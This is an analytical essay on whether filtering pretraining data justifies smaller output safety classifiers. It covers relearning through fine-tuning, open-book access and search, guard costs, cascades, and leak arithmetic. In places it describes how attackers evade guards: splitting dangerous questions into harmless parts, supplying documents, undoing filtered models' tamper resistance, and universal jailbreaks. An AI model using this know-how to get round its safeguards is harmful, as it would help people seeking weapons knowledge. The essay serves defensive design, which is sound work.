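Suppose, with invented figures, that an input guard misses 5 per cent of dangerous requests and that an unfiltered generator gives useful answers to 80 per cent of the ones it receives. Out of 1,000 dangerous requests, 50 get past the guard and 40 produce useful answers. If a filtered generator gives useful answers to only 4 per cent, the same guard allows 2 useful answers. The developer could then use a guard that misses half the requests, ten times as many, and still allow only 20 useful answers, half the original number. But if the filter is less thorough and the generator can answer 10 per cent usefully, the worse guard allows 50, more than the original system did. No published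 figure shows which case is closer to a real filtered generator.

Harm may fall faster still when a user needs many answers. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model of a long technical process in which the user must get every step right. They assume a 95 per cent chance of success at each step with full detail, and 50 per cent with half as much. The user would then have a 60 per cent chance of completing a ten-step process with full detail, and about a 0.1 per cent chance with half. If a filtered generator gave half the detail at every step, a guard could miss all ten requests and the user would still almost certainly fail. Sharma and colleagues stress that the model is only illustrative. It treats the steps as independent, and real users can notice a failure and ask again.

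The objection is strongest for direct requests for specialist facts that the filter removed. It is weaker for indirect and split requests, because a skilled user can turn one dangerous question into several about ordinary chemistry or biology, which the developer deliberately left in the training data. A filtered generator may answer those well, and an output guard will find nothing wrong with any single answer. To catch the problem, a guard would need to see all the answers and understand how they fit together. The objection also holds only if the user has not supplied the missing knowledge in the prompt.

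Even where blocking a request matters less, the developer can still learn something from it about the person who made it. Someone who gets a useless answer about a dangerous subject may try another model or a library, and the developer may be the first to see any sign of what they are attempting. Sharma and colleagues suggest monitoring alongside their guards, mainly to discover new kinds of attack. Developers could use the same records to identify accounts that repeatedly ask about dangerous subjects.

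A weak guard could do this job well if its mistakes were random, but in LatchBio's test they were not. Suppose a guard with random mistakes flags 30 per cent of dangerous requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones, and the operator reviews any account with three or more flags in ten requests. That would catch about 62 per cent of dangerous users and fewer than 1 in 8,000 harmless ones. But a guard that reacts to disease names would flag a malaria researcher almost every day, while a skilled attacker who avoided such words might never be flagged, so the operator would end up reviewing mostly biologists.

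Monitoring has an advantage over blocking because it doesn't have to happen in real time. The operator can run a large model over stored conversations hours later and look at a whole series of requests together, which is the only way to notice a request that someone has split into parts. Filtering may therefore let a developer relax the real-time input guard on the filtered subject, provided that a slower, more knowledgeable monitor still reads the requests.

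## How fine-tuning and supplied documents bring sophisticated output back

A filtered generator can still acquire information about the dangerous subject, although steps 2 and 3 assume it can't. Someone can fine-tune it on text about the subject, or a user or search tool can put such text in its prompt. The generator may then write accurate, specific answers, and a guard that the developer shrank because of the filter will have to classify them.

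### Relearning the filtered subject

O'Brien and colleagues simulated an attacker who has the weights by fine-tuning their filtered models on 24,453 documents of proxy biology, going through the collection twice. This took 10,000 updates to the weights and 305 million tokens, about one for every 1,800 in pretraining. The models' scores rose, but according to O'Brien's summary on LessWrong they stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. In the paper's comparison, filtering resisted fine-tuning more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training.

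The team also fine-tuned the models with the same settings on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to see whether harmless training would undo the safeguards by accident. The filtered models' proxy scores did not change, but models protected by circuit breaking soon lost their protection, probably because circuit breaking, like unlearning, leaves much of the knowledge in the weights.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their medical models on research papers and counted the tokens each model needed to predict medical text as well as the unfiltered one did. They also tested an unfiltered model after applying an unlearning method that pushes the model's internal representation of medical text towards random noise. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the unlearned model, one trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many,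 and one filtered by document needed only 1.5 times as many. The advantage of document filtering is modest, but it matters most in practice because developers who filter seem mostly to filter by document.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, ran a similar test on models of up to about a billion weights, again with medicine as the filtered subject. They also tried something stronger than filtering. Once every 50 steps of pretraining, they took a step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. These are the numbers of tokens of medical text that brought their largest models level with an unfiltered one:

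| Safeguard | Tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | about 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | about 150,000 |
| Token filtering | about 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | about 2.1 million |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by 20 and hardly affected general text, though answers to biology questions got somewhat worse than under filtering alone. Even so, the attacker's 2.1 million tokens are a small dataset, about one token for every 10,000 in pretraining.

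These figures are hard to reconcile with O'Brien and colleagues' result, in which 305 million tokens failed to restore the models. The two studies used different models, filters and subjects, but the difference in measurement probably matters most. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with an exam, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers. A model can get better at that by learning vocabulary and phrasing before it has learned many facts.

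If that explanation is right, a lightly fine-tuned generator would cause problems for an output guard. It could write like a specialist without a specialist's knowledge, so its crude text would look sophisticated, which is the opposite of what step 4 requires. No study appears to have published samples from such a model, so this remains an inference from the two sets of results.

### What relearning costs, and whether size helps

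Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone could undo the filter used by O'Brien and colleagues for less than $100, based on the price of one fine-tuning run of about ten hours on one high-end chip. But the scores in those runs never caught up with the unfiltered model's, so $100 is better read as the price of trying to undo the filter.

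Maiwald and colleagues removed virus proteins from the training data of models that predict missing parts of protein sequences. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all the lost performance and cost about $80 for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights. These models don't write prose, so the result is only weak evidence about output guards. But it shows that filtering can fail quickly when an attacker has exactly the data that the developer removed.

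Getting that data may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for making the WMDP datasets and exams, and expect that collecting truly dangerous text would take expert help. They add that nobody understands well how the quality of such a collection affects the result. The data would be easier to collect for a subject whose literature is mostly public.

Larger language models have needed less retraining relative to their pretraining. Rathi and Radford found this for every method they tested, measuring fine-tuning against pretraining compute. In Glarou and Jaggi's work, a document-filtered model with 113 million weights needed about 130,000 tokens to recover. A model with nine times the weights and nine times the pretraining data needed about 100,000, which was roughly one-twelfth as large a share of its pretraining data.

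Maiwald and colleagues found instead that the share grew with model size. But they gave every model the same amount of pretraining data, whereas the other two teams gave larger models more, which may explain part of the disagreement. Nobody seems to have measured the share in language models above 1.8 billion weights. If it kept shrinking as models grew, a commercial generator could relearn the material from a tiny amount of text compared with what its developer had filtered out.

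Researchers also dispute why filtered models resist relearning. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, tested the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released. They report that preparing the weights in a way that takes little compute and leaves a model's answers unchanged can erase or even reverse the filtered model's advantage. They conclude that missing knowledge alone does not guarantee slow relearning. Because an attacker needs the weights to do this, the finding weakens the case for filtering as a defence for open models more than the case for filtering to support guards behind an API.

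### When the provider runs the fine-tuning

A provider that offers fine-tuning through an API does the training itself, keeps the weights and sees every document the customer uploads. In a blog post for EleutherAI, O'Brien and colleagues grant that safeguards that merely suppress knowledge are plausible, but only where users go through interfaces the developer monitors. API fine-tuning is such a setting, and the provider can check the data before training and the model afterward.

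The WikiText result is reassuring for most customers. Fine-tuning a filtered generator on a company's contracts or support tickets should not add knowledge of the dangerous subject, so the provider has no reason to change the output guard.

Screening documents is harder when the customer works in the life sciences. The documents that raised the filtered models' scores were proxy text, which is harmless by design, and a drug company's papers could closely resemble them. A check that looks only for weapons material would let those papers through. If the provider instead rejected anything close to the dangerous subject, it would turn away the customers with the best reason to want fine-tuning in biology.

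The amount of text that gets past a check also matters. If a hypothetical customer uploaded 20 million tokens on the filtered subject, and the check caught 98 per cent of them, the recall of the keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues used, about 400,000 tokens would remain. That is four times what Glarou and Jaggi needed to bring their document-filtered model level, though matching a small model on medical text is far from restoring weapons knowledge in a large one. But a provider that sees 98 per cent of an upload flagged will presumably reject the whole thing. In this respect, checking an upload is easier than filtering a pretraining corpus, most of which the developer has to keep.

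Checking the finished model may be more useful. The provider could give every fine-tuned version the same proxy exam before release and compare its score with the original's. A version whose score had risen would get the guard that an unfiltered generator needs. This would miss a model that had relearned something the exam doesn't cover. The exam should also include written answers as well as multiple choice, since fluency and knowledge can differ widely.

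Once fine-tuning has restored a generator's hazardous knowledge, filtering no longer helps the output guard. The prompts can look ordinary, so the dangerous material may appear only in the answer. A guard that the provider had trained to treat expertise as a sign of safety, as discussed under *What an output classifier has to tell apart*, would now misjudge the most dangerous answers.

### The open-book test

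Supplied documents restore sophisticated output without any training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from their proxy collection, having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The aim was questions that an expert could answer without help and that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with the abstract. Each model answered the questions both without the abstract (closed-book) and with it in the prompt (*open-book*).

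When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. This is unsurprising, since a filter removes facts but not reading comprehension, which the developer wants to keep. But it means step 3 fails, because a filtered generator's output can be as accurate as the text it is given.

Circuit breaking did block the open-book route, as models with it mostly failed the questions even when the answer was in the prompt. The method adds small sets of trainable weights at several layers of a finished model. Training keeps the model's activations unchanged on harmless text but pushes them at right angles to their former direction on dangerous text, so that later layers receive scrambled information. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking also resisted attacks that neither method resisted well alone, such as prompts full of worked examples.

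No model withstood fine-tuning and open-book access together. An API provider that sells both fine-tuning and search offers that combination to every customer whose data passes the check. Harmless fine-tuning on WikiText quickly undid circuit breaking in unfiltered models, and it might do the same in filtered ones. A customer with innocent data would then get a model that still lacked the filtered knowledge when closed-book but could again use any dangerous document it was given. The paper reports no test of this case.

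Circuit breaking could also affect activation probes, because it scrambles the activations they read. A probe trained before circuit breaking might stop working, while one trained afterwards might easily detect the scrambling. This too appears untested.

The open-book test is limited evidence about guards because the models answered multiple-choice questions and wrote no text. The questions were also deliberately easy, so that a reader with no background could answer them from the abstract. The test therefore shows that a filtered model can find a fact in a supplied text, but not that it can explain a difficult paper, reconcile two of them, or notice that a method would fail in the user's circumstances. An attacker would want these harder kinds of help, and a generator without background knowledge might provide them badly.

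When a prompt contained medical terms, Rathi and Radford's filtered models repeated them in their answers but almost always used them wrongly. But these models were small and had no documents to read. A larger generator that kept its general biology knowledge would probably make much better use of a paper.

A newer test with a larger filtered model would help to settle this, but none seems to be public. Some large models have been trained on partly filtered data. In autumn 2026, O'Brien mentioned the developer Moonshot, which said it had filtered its training data to curb the hacking ability of a new Kimi model. O'Brien described the results on the company's private benchmarks as weak. No published work shows what such a model does with a relevant document in its prompt.

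### Search makes the open-book case ordinary

Since 2025, developers have made it routine for models to fetch documents themselves instead of relying on users to paste them in. In February 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described new web search and web fetch tools that Anthropic had released for its API alongside Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. With these tools, Claude writes and runs code that filters irrelevant parts out of search results before the results enter the prompt.

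Ordinary chat has moved the same way. In August 2026 Willison shared figures from a third party that tracks ChatGPT's searches. The share of queries that ChatGPT restricted to a named website had been below 0.5 per cent for weeks, then jumped to 16 or 17 per cent on 8 August. The figures cover only the prompts that the third party monitors, but they suggest that the model increasingly chooses which sources to consult. An agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, may read dozens of pages this way before answering.

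The quality of the text that the output guard checks then depends on the web and on the generator's reading ability. Filtering pretraining data doesn't change what is on the web, and developers are trying hard to improve models' reading ability. Dangerous content may also appear outside the final answer, such as in an agent's working notes or a file it creates, so the guard has to check those as well.

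A provider could screen search results and drop pages on the dangerous subject before they enter the prompt. This suits a small classifier, which only has to recognise a page's subject. But a classifier trained on the same labels as the pretraining filter would tend to miss the same documents. The abstracts in the open-book test came from published science, so a screen strict enough to block them would also stop biologists from using the model to read their own literature.

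The screen would also have to process much more text than the output guard. If, to use invented figures, a 500-token answer drew on five pages of 4,000 tokens each, the screen would process 20,000 tokens and the output guard only 500. The provider could check popular pages once and store the verdicts, but it could not do this for files that users upload. The screen could easily use more compute than the filter saved on the output guard, unless the screen were very small or the input guard already processed the whole prompt.

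### Does a good enough guard make filtering redundant?

Some critics of filtering say that supplied documents make it pointless. They argue that even if a filter removed all the dangerous knowledge and nothing else, worked at every scale, and survived every attack on the weights, the generator could still find the knowledge with a search tool and reason about it in its prompt. To prevent that, the developer must either train the model not to use such material or run guards that catch it when it does. A developer with a method good enough to do this no longer needs the filter, because the same method would stop the model from using dangerous knowledge it learned in pretraining.

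A screen that recognises dangerous documents could work well and still be little help against a clever closed-book jailbreak, which draws the answer from the generator's memory. When dangerous material arrives in a document, the input guard can check the expert text before the generator writes anything. When the material comes from memory, the guards receive only a request, which may be disguised, and then have to classify the answer as it appears. A provider with a good document screen and a mediocre output guard would therefore benefit from a generator trained on filtered data.

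The objection is stronger when a provider's exchange guard reads everything, including supplied documents, and uses them to judge the answer. If that guard works well enough on answers based on supplied papers, it should also work well enough on answers based on papers the model remembers from pretraining. Filtering is then a backup for the cases the guard misses, which is still worth having.

Both answers are reasons to filter, but they don't support step 5, because neither is a reason for the provider to shrink a guard that has to handle expert documents.

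O'Brien and colleagues offered a different reply in a footnote to *Deep Ignorance*. They wrote that if an attacker can give the model a search tool, the model probably adds little, because the attacker could use the same tool without the model. If so, sophisticated open-book answers would matter less than they appear to, and an output guard could miss some of them without much harm.

O'Brien has since withdrawn the argument, attributing it to "over-indexing on the chatbot era of Summer 2025". O'Brien now gives the example of knowing how to code but still getting a great deal of help from Claude agents that run experiments around the clock. Similarly, having the documents is only a small part of an attacker's work. Someone still has to find the right ones, understand them, see where they conflict and work out what to do when something goes wrong.

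The withdrawal is persuasive about agents in general, but the example comes from software, where an agent can carry out the whole task and check its own results. Much laboratory work is physical, and a chatbot that quotes a paper back to someone who already has it may add little. The footnote therefore still applies to some extent to a short conversation about a document the user supplied, but very little to an agent that searches, reads and plans on the user's behalf, which is the use providers are now building for.

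O'Brien currently thinks a robust solution would have to stop open models both from learning dangerous knowledge and from reasoning about it when it is supplied in the prompt, and that this requires new science more than scaling up known techniques. A provider that serves its model through an API can rely on guards for the second problem, so those guards need to be good.

### Opening dual-use databases to trusted users

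In another footnote, *Deep Ignorance* suggests a use for this weakness. Since a filtered generator can use dangerous knowledge when someone supplies it, a provider could keep such knowledge in a separate database and let the generator consult it only when working for a trusted user, such as a vetted vaccine laboratory. The provider could add to the database, correct it or withdraw a user's access without any retraining.

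The alternative is to keep two models. Maiwald and colleagues point out that a removable part of the network, as in Anthropic's research with AE Studio, would allow this, and the provider could reserve the complete version for trusted users. A developer might also continue training the filtered generator on the documents that the filter removed. But the fine-tuning experiments suggest that whatever makes a model hard for an attacker to retrain could also make it hard for its own developer to retrain. The models of O'Brien and colleagues had still not caught up with unfiltered models after 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. The suppression that Glarou and Jaggi recommend would presumably require still more training.

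A database avoids that drawback, but the generator has to read expert material without having studied the subject. The open-book test was too easy to show how well it would do this. A specialist might find the second model much more useful.

Under either design, the output guard has a different job for trusted users than for everyone else. Trusted users need expert text on the dangerous subject, so a guard that blocked it would defeat the purpose. The provider would have to rely on checking who these users are and reviewing what they do, and use a guard only for the few requests that nobody should make. For all other users, the database doesn't change the guard's job, as long as the provider also controls the other ways hazardous text can reach the model. If the ordinary service can search the open web or accept uploaded files, locking the database keeps out only the material that is hard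 to find elsewhere.

### Which deployments could use a smaller output guard

These judgements combine the experiments above with inference, since none of the experiments included an output guard.

| Deployment | Likely output on the filtered subject | Could the output guard be smaller? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book chat | Mostly crude, if the filter was thorough | Perhaps |
| Chat with search or uploaded files | As good as the documents and the generator's reading of them | Only if something else screens the documents |
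| Agent with search and other tools | The same, spread over many steps | No |
| Fine-tuned on unrelated data | As in closed-book chat, if there are no documents | Perhaps |
| Fine-tuned on related science | Anything up to the unfiltered level | Only if tests show that little knowledge has returned |
| Trusted user with a dual-use database | Expert, by design | Needs different rules, not a smaller guard |

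The argument is strongest for closed-book chat, but even there it depends on step 1, and on step 4 unless the operator's rules allow crude text. A provider could strengthen the argument by releasing a filtered generator with no search tool, file uploads or fine-tuning. Few customers would now choose such a product for serious work, though it might do as a children's tutor or a customer-service bot.

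In chat with search, the provider knows which answers drew on documents because its own software put the documents in the prompt. It could send answers written without documents to a small output guard and the rest to a large one. It would have to check the whole conversation for documents, since a paper the generator read ten turns ago can still shape its next answer. Users can also type in facts they found elsewhere, so the provider would also need to treat long or technical prompts as documents.

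The same sorting is more clear-cut for fine-tuned models because the provider can assign a guard to each customer's version of the generator. A version trained on legal contracts could use the small guard, as ordinary closed-book chat does, while one trained on virology papers would go to the large guard from the start. If a customer adds search to the contract model, its answers need the large guard whenever a document is in the prompt, and the provider should assume that the model has lost any circuit breaking the original generator had.

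## Whether a smaller output guard is worth its risk

A provider that runs a small output guard for some conversations and a large one for others takes on extra work and some extra risk. That makes sense only if the small guard saves enough money, and on the 2025 figures it saves very little.

### The output guard's share of the 2025 bill

Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7 per cent overhead of their guards rather than measuring it directly. They counted the tokens in 1,000 randomly chosen exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and multiplied the counts by Anthropic's API prices for each model. The average exchange had 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens.

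Their paper doesn't list prices, so the table below uses assumed prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for the generator, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $0.80 per million input tokens for the guards, which the team built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Item | Tokens per exchange | Assumed price per million | Cost of a million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator reads the input | 19,323 | $3.00 | $57,969 |
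| Generator writes the answer | 607 | $15.00 | $9,108 |
| Input guard reads the input | 19,323 | $0.80 | $15,458 |
| Output guard reads the answer | 607 | $0.80 | $486 |

The guards add $15,944 to the generator's $67,077, or 23.8 per cent. That is within 0.1 percentage points of the published figure, so the assumed prices are probably right. At $1 per million tokens for the guards, the overhead would be almost 30 per cent.

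The input guard accounts for about 23 percentage points of the overhead and the output guard for 0.7. The output guard adds so little because answers made up only 3 per cent of the tokens, and reading an answer takes much less compute per token than writing one. If filtering worked so well that a developer could switch the output guard off, the developer would save 0.7 per cent of the compute used to run the generator. Replacing the output guard with one a third of the size would save about 0.5 per cent, if compute rises in proportion to size.

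### Why checking answers became more expensive

The figures in *Constitutional Classifiers++* imply that the output check takes up a much larger share of the compute. The exchange guard used about 50 per cent more compute than the older pair of guards, and Cunningham and colleagues attribute the increase to using a larger model to read the answers.

Suppose that reading the prompts uses 100 units of compute in both systems and that the old output guard used none. The new system then uses 150 units, 50 of them to check answers. If the old output guard did use some compute, the new check must use more than 50 units. Checking answers therefore takes at least a third of the exchange guard's compute. By contrast, at the 2025 token counts, a guard of one size reading both prompts and answers would use only 3 per cent of its compute on the answers.

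Cunningham and colleagues give no token counts, so the reason for the gap is uncertain, but caching is one of three plausible explanations. In a long conversation, each new turn sends all the earlier turns through the model again, and a provider can store and reuse its earlier work on them. Anthropic passes part of this saving on to customers. According to BGR's *Claude Fable 5.1 Vs Claude Mythos 5.1*, a cached input token for its Fable model cost a tenth of the normal price until September 2026, when the company cut it to a fortieth. If 90 per cent of the 19,323 input tokens came from the cache at a tenth of the price, the answers' share of the guard's bill would rise from 3 to 14 per cent.

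Longer answers could make up the rest. If the average answer were also three times as long, the share would reach a third. Models that reason at length before answering write far more than 607 tokens, and a guard may have to process the reasoning too.

The third possible explanation is that an exchange guard checks the answer in batches and needs the prompt as context for each one. If each batch added a tenth of the prompt's price, five batches would add the missing 50 per cent without longer answers. Cunningham and colleagues write that caching makes these repeated checks feasible without significant overhead, so this explanation may be the weakest of the three.

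A smaller output check could save many times more in 2026 than the 2025 prices suggest. But an exchange guard has to understand the request as well as the answer, and filtering does not make the request easier to understand. A developer could get this saving by returning to a separate, small output guard, though that would also bring back the weaknesses that led Anthropic to stop using one.

### What cascades leave to save

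Developers have found a cheaper way to cut the bill. In a *cascade*, a cheap guard reads everything and passes only suspicious items to an expensive one. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers*, Cunningham and colleagues give the cost as

total cost = cost of stage 1 + *f* × cost of stage 2

where *f* is the share of harmless items that the first stage passes on. They ignore harmful items, which are a negligible part of real traffic. Because the first stage only decides what deserves a closer look, it can raise many false alarms without refusing anybody.

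These are the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared in the later paper.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attack queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange guard | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange guards | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange guard | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

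The two-guard cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange guard, and the system with a probe used about 40 times less. The probe system also had the lowest vulnerability rate. However, attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject, for the two-guard cascade. They needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The costs fit together if the second-stage guard, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, would cost about 64 on this scale when run on all traffic. The first guard in the cascade was a third of that size, which gives 21.4, and about 10 per cent of traffic went on to the second, which adds 6.4. In the last system the probe costs almost nothing and passes on 5.5 per cent of traffic, and 5.5 per cent of 64 is 3.5. On this reading, a newer guard and better software cut the cost from 150 to 64 before the cascade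 saved anything. (The team puts that first reduction at a factor of three, where these figures imply 2.3.)

If the older pair of guards added about 23.7 per cent to the generator's compute, as in 2025, the system with a probe would add about 0.8 per cent on this scale, nearly all of it for the second-stage guard. This estimate is rough, because the guards and generators differed.

Filtering could reduce that remainder in two ways, and neither looks promising. The developer could shrink the second-stage guard to a third of its size, which would save a little over 0.5 per cent of the generator's cost. But this guard handles the difficult cases, and it reads requests as well as answers. Alternatively, a filtered generator might write fewer suspicious answers, so that the probe sent fewer exchanges to the second stage. However, attacks are rare and the system refused only 0.05 per cent of traffic,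 so it allowed at least 99 in 100 of the exchanges that the probe sent on. Many of those probably came from students and scientists, who would ask a filtered generator the same questions.

Speed is no reason to prefer a small separate guard either, although a small guard can be faster than a large one. A separate output guard delays each piece of text by at least the time the guard takes to process it, and a cascade delays the few items that reach its second stage. A probe avoids most of this delay because it runs while the generator is writing.

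### When filtering makes up for a weaker guard

Filtering has a better claim to reduce risk than cost, and a simple inequality shows how much of that reduction a weaker guard would use up. Call it a *leak* when sophisticated hazardous content reaches an attacker. Suppose that attackers make *A* attempts, and that an unfiltered generator would write sophisticated content in response to every one. With a large guard, the number of leaks is

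*A* × *m*(large)

where *m*(large) is the guard's miss rate. With a filtered generator, only a share *s* of the attempts can still bring out sophisticated content. Behind a small guard, the number of leaks is

*A* × *s* × *m*(small)

The filtered system leaks no more than the unfiltered one if

*s* ≤ *m*(large) / *m*(small)

By this standard, a guard that misses ten times as much is therefore acceptable only if filtering removes sophisticated content from at least nine in ten attacks.

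With invented numbers, suppose there are 10,000 attacks, and the large guard misses 1 per cent of sophisticated answers and the small one 10 per cent. Five per cent of attackers supply documents that restore the generator's ability in full. The other 95 per cent rely on what the generator has learned, and the filter has left enough knowledge for 2 per cent of their attacks to work. Then

*s* = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069

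which is below the limit of 0.1. The leaks for each combination are these.

| Generator | Large guard | Small guard |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100 | 1,000 |
| Filtered, 5% of attackers supply documents | 7 | 69 |
| Filtered, all attackers supply documents | 100 | 1,000 |

The filtered generator with the small guard leaks 69 times, against 100 for the unfiltered generator with the large one, so the argument for a smaller guard holds in this example, but only narrowly. The two systems leak equally when about 8 per cent of attackers supply documents, and the small guard leaks 1,000 times if all of them do. That share will probably rise, because attackers who notice that the generator lacks hazardous knowledge have an obvious reason to supply it in documents.

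The comparison between 69 and 100 leaks also makes the small guard look better than it is. A developer that has already filtered its data could keep the large guard and have 7 leaks. Shrinking the guard therefore adds 62 leaks, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much money it saves.

If one exchange in every 10,000 were an attack (another invented figure), 10,000 attacks would come with 100 million exchanges. At the 2025 prices, running the output guard on those exchanges would cost about $48,600. A guard a third of the size would save about $32,400, or roughly $520 for each extra leak. If attacks were a hundred times rarer, the saving would be about $52,000 per extra leak. An operator worried about weapons would probably reject the smaller guard at $520 per leak, and might well reject it at $52,000.

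The example assumes that the small guard misses the same share of all the sophisticated text it sees. It may do worse on the knowledge that survived filtering, because a guard and a filter trained on similar labels can miss the same material. In the example, 190 of the 690 dangerous answers come from surviving knowledge. If the small guard missed half of those instead of a tenth, the leaks would rise from 69 to 145, and the filtered system would leak more than the original. The filtered system loses its advantage once the guard misses about 26 per cent of the answers that come from surviving knowledge.

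The layer-by-layer test by Sharma and colleagues gives a rough value for the output guard's miss rate. Adding an output guard behind the input guard cut successful attacks from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, so the output guard missed about a quarter of the attacks that reached it. Switching it off would raise the miss rate to 100 per cent. By the inequality, a developer could do that without more leaks if filtering left no more than a quarter of those attacks able to obtain sophisticated content, a much easier condition to meet than one in ten. But attackers who get past a good input guard are likely to be the more skilled ones, who are also more likely to have documents or to know how to split up a question.

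Miss rates also leave out what a user sees before a guard stops an answer. Sharma and colleagues took about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and cut each blocked answer at the token where the output guard would have stopped it. In 1.17 per cent of the attempts, the part already shown was harmful, in addition to the 3.3 per cent that the system had not blocked. A smaller guard would probably need to read more of an answer before its score crossed the threshold. With a filtered generator and no documents to draw on, the extra text would be mostly crude, which modestly favours the small guard.

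### Partial answers in long processes

Counting leaks treats every leaked answer as equally harmful, but an attacker may need many good answers. The illustrative model by Sharma and colleagues, which came up under *Why input guards still have to understand skilled requests*, assumes a process of *N* steps with these properties:

- The user has to complete every step.
- All steps are equally difficult, and success at one does not affect the others.
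- The user completes a step 95 per cent of the time with an answer as detailed as an unguarded model's, 50 per cent of the time with half that detail, and 5 per cent of the time with less.
- The chance of getting a detailed answer past the guards is the same at every step and independent of the other steps.

To estimate that last chance, the team used the best performance by any attacker on their prototype, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. They assumed a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer and a 40 per cent chance of a half-detailed one, which gives a success rate per step of

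0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

and a success rate for the whole process of 0.77 multiplied by itself *N* times.

| Steps | Full detail every time | Best attacker on the prototype | Half detail every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% | 50% |
| 3 | 86% | 46% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% | practically 0 |

Halving the detail roughly halves the user's chances for one step and cuts them by a factor of about 600 for ten steps. The team reports a median reduction of about 100,000-fold for 50 steps with their guards in place.

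This favours filtering, since a generator that is vague about a whole subject will be vague at nearly every step. But the effect weakens quickly when users supply their own documents. If a user has documents for nine of ten steps and gets half the detail for the last, the chance of finishing is about 32 per cent, more than half of what an unfiltered, unguarded generator would give.

The model also makes a small guard look safer than it is. If a guard misses 10 per cent of answers independently at each step, the chance of ten misses in a row is one in ten billion. But a universal jailbreak that gets past the guard once will usually get past it again, so the misses are not independent. The risk for a long process therefore depends mainly on whether anyone can find such a jailbreak, which a miss rate on a fixed set of test items does not measure. A developer who wanted to use a smaller guard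 would have to pay attackers to look for one, as Cunningham and colleagues did. Their attackers found no jailbreak that got the system with a probe to answer all eight questions.

The assumption that steps are independent is also a poor one for skilled users. Someone who can already do most of a process may need only one answer, which puts them in the first row of the table, where partial answers are still useful. They will also notice mistakes. Anthropic had experts and generalists test Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it released in September 2026, on weapons scenarios. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Crude output therefore strongly hinders a novice with a long task but does little to stop a specialist with a short one.

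### Sending conversations to different guards

In the worked example, most of the small guard's leaks come from attackers who supply documents. Suppose the provider sorts conversations as described under *How fine-tuning and supplied documents bring sophisticated output back*, so that the small guard handles only closed-book chat. With the same invented numbers, the 500 attacks with documents go to the large guard, which leaks 5. The other 9,500 go to the small guard and produce 190 sophisticated answers, of which 19 leak. The total is 24 leaks, compared with 69 for the small guard alone and 7 for the large guard alone.

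This arrangement also keeps the total at or below 100 leaks however many attackers bring documents, as long as the filter leaves sophisticated knowledge available to no more than 10 per cent of closed-book attacks. If every attacker brings documents, all the attacks go to the large guard and the system leaks 100 times, no more than the unfiltered generator did.

That holds only if the sorting is reliable. If a fifth of the attackers with documents type in the key facts themselves, so that their conversations look closed-book, the leaks rise from 24 to 33, which is still tolerable. But if every attacker has documents and a fifth of them evade the sorting, the small guard leaks 200 times and the large one 80, for a total almost three times that of the original system. Extra routes through a system also add places for ordinary software faults. One apparent universal jailbreak of the 2025 prototype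 worked only because an implementation error let attackers receive up to 128 tokens after the output guard had flagged the answer.

The savings would also be small. If half of all output tokens came from closed-book chat, using a guard a third of the size there would save about 0.24 per cent of the generator's cost at 2025 prices. The long outputs that make guards expensive probably come mostly from agents, which read many documents and need the large guard. A provider would therefore save least on closed-book chat, where a small guard is safest.

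A cascade sorts by content instead of by source, so it deals with the attacker who types facts in by hand. A provider could combine the two methods by running a probe on every conversation, with a low threshold when documents are present and a higher one when they aren't, so that more of the risky traffic reaches the large guard. The provider would still need the large guard, and as in any cascade, attacks that the first stage misses would never reach it.

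### One model with two sets of guards

Developers have sorted their traffic this way for some time, though not because of filtering. Cunningham and colleagues describe a setup from OpenAI's 2025 system cards in which a fast classifier decides only whether text is about biology, and one that needs more compute then checks the text the first has flagged. Small classifiers recognise subjects well, so this arrangement makes sense whether or not the developer has filtered the generator's pretraining data.

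Anthropic went further in 2026 by varying the guards from one customer to another. Its June announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use, but an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered queries on some topics. Mythos 5 lifted some of these safeguards for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The company repeated the arrangement on 1 September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights according to the system card. Vetted biologists can get Mythos with looser biology safeguards, and Anthropic promises the same in the card for vetted security specialists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same kind of programme for a later model.

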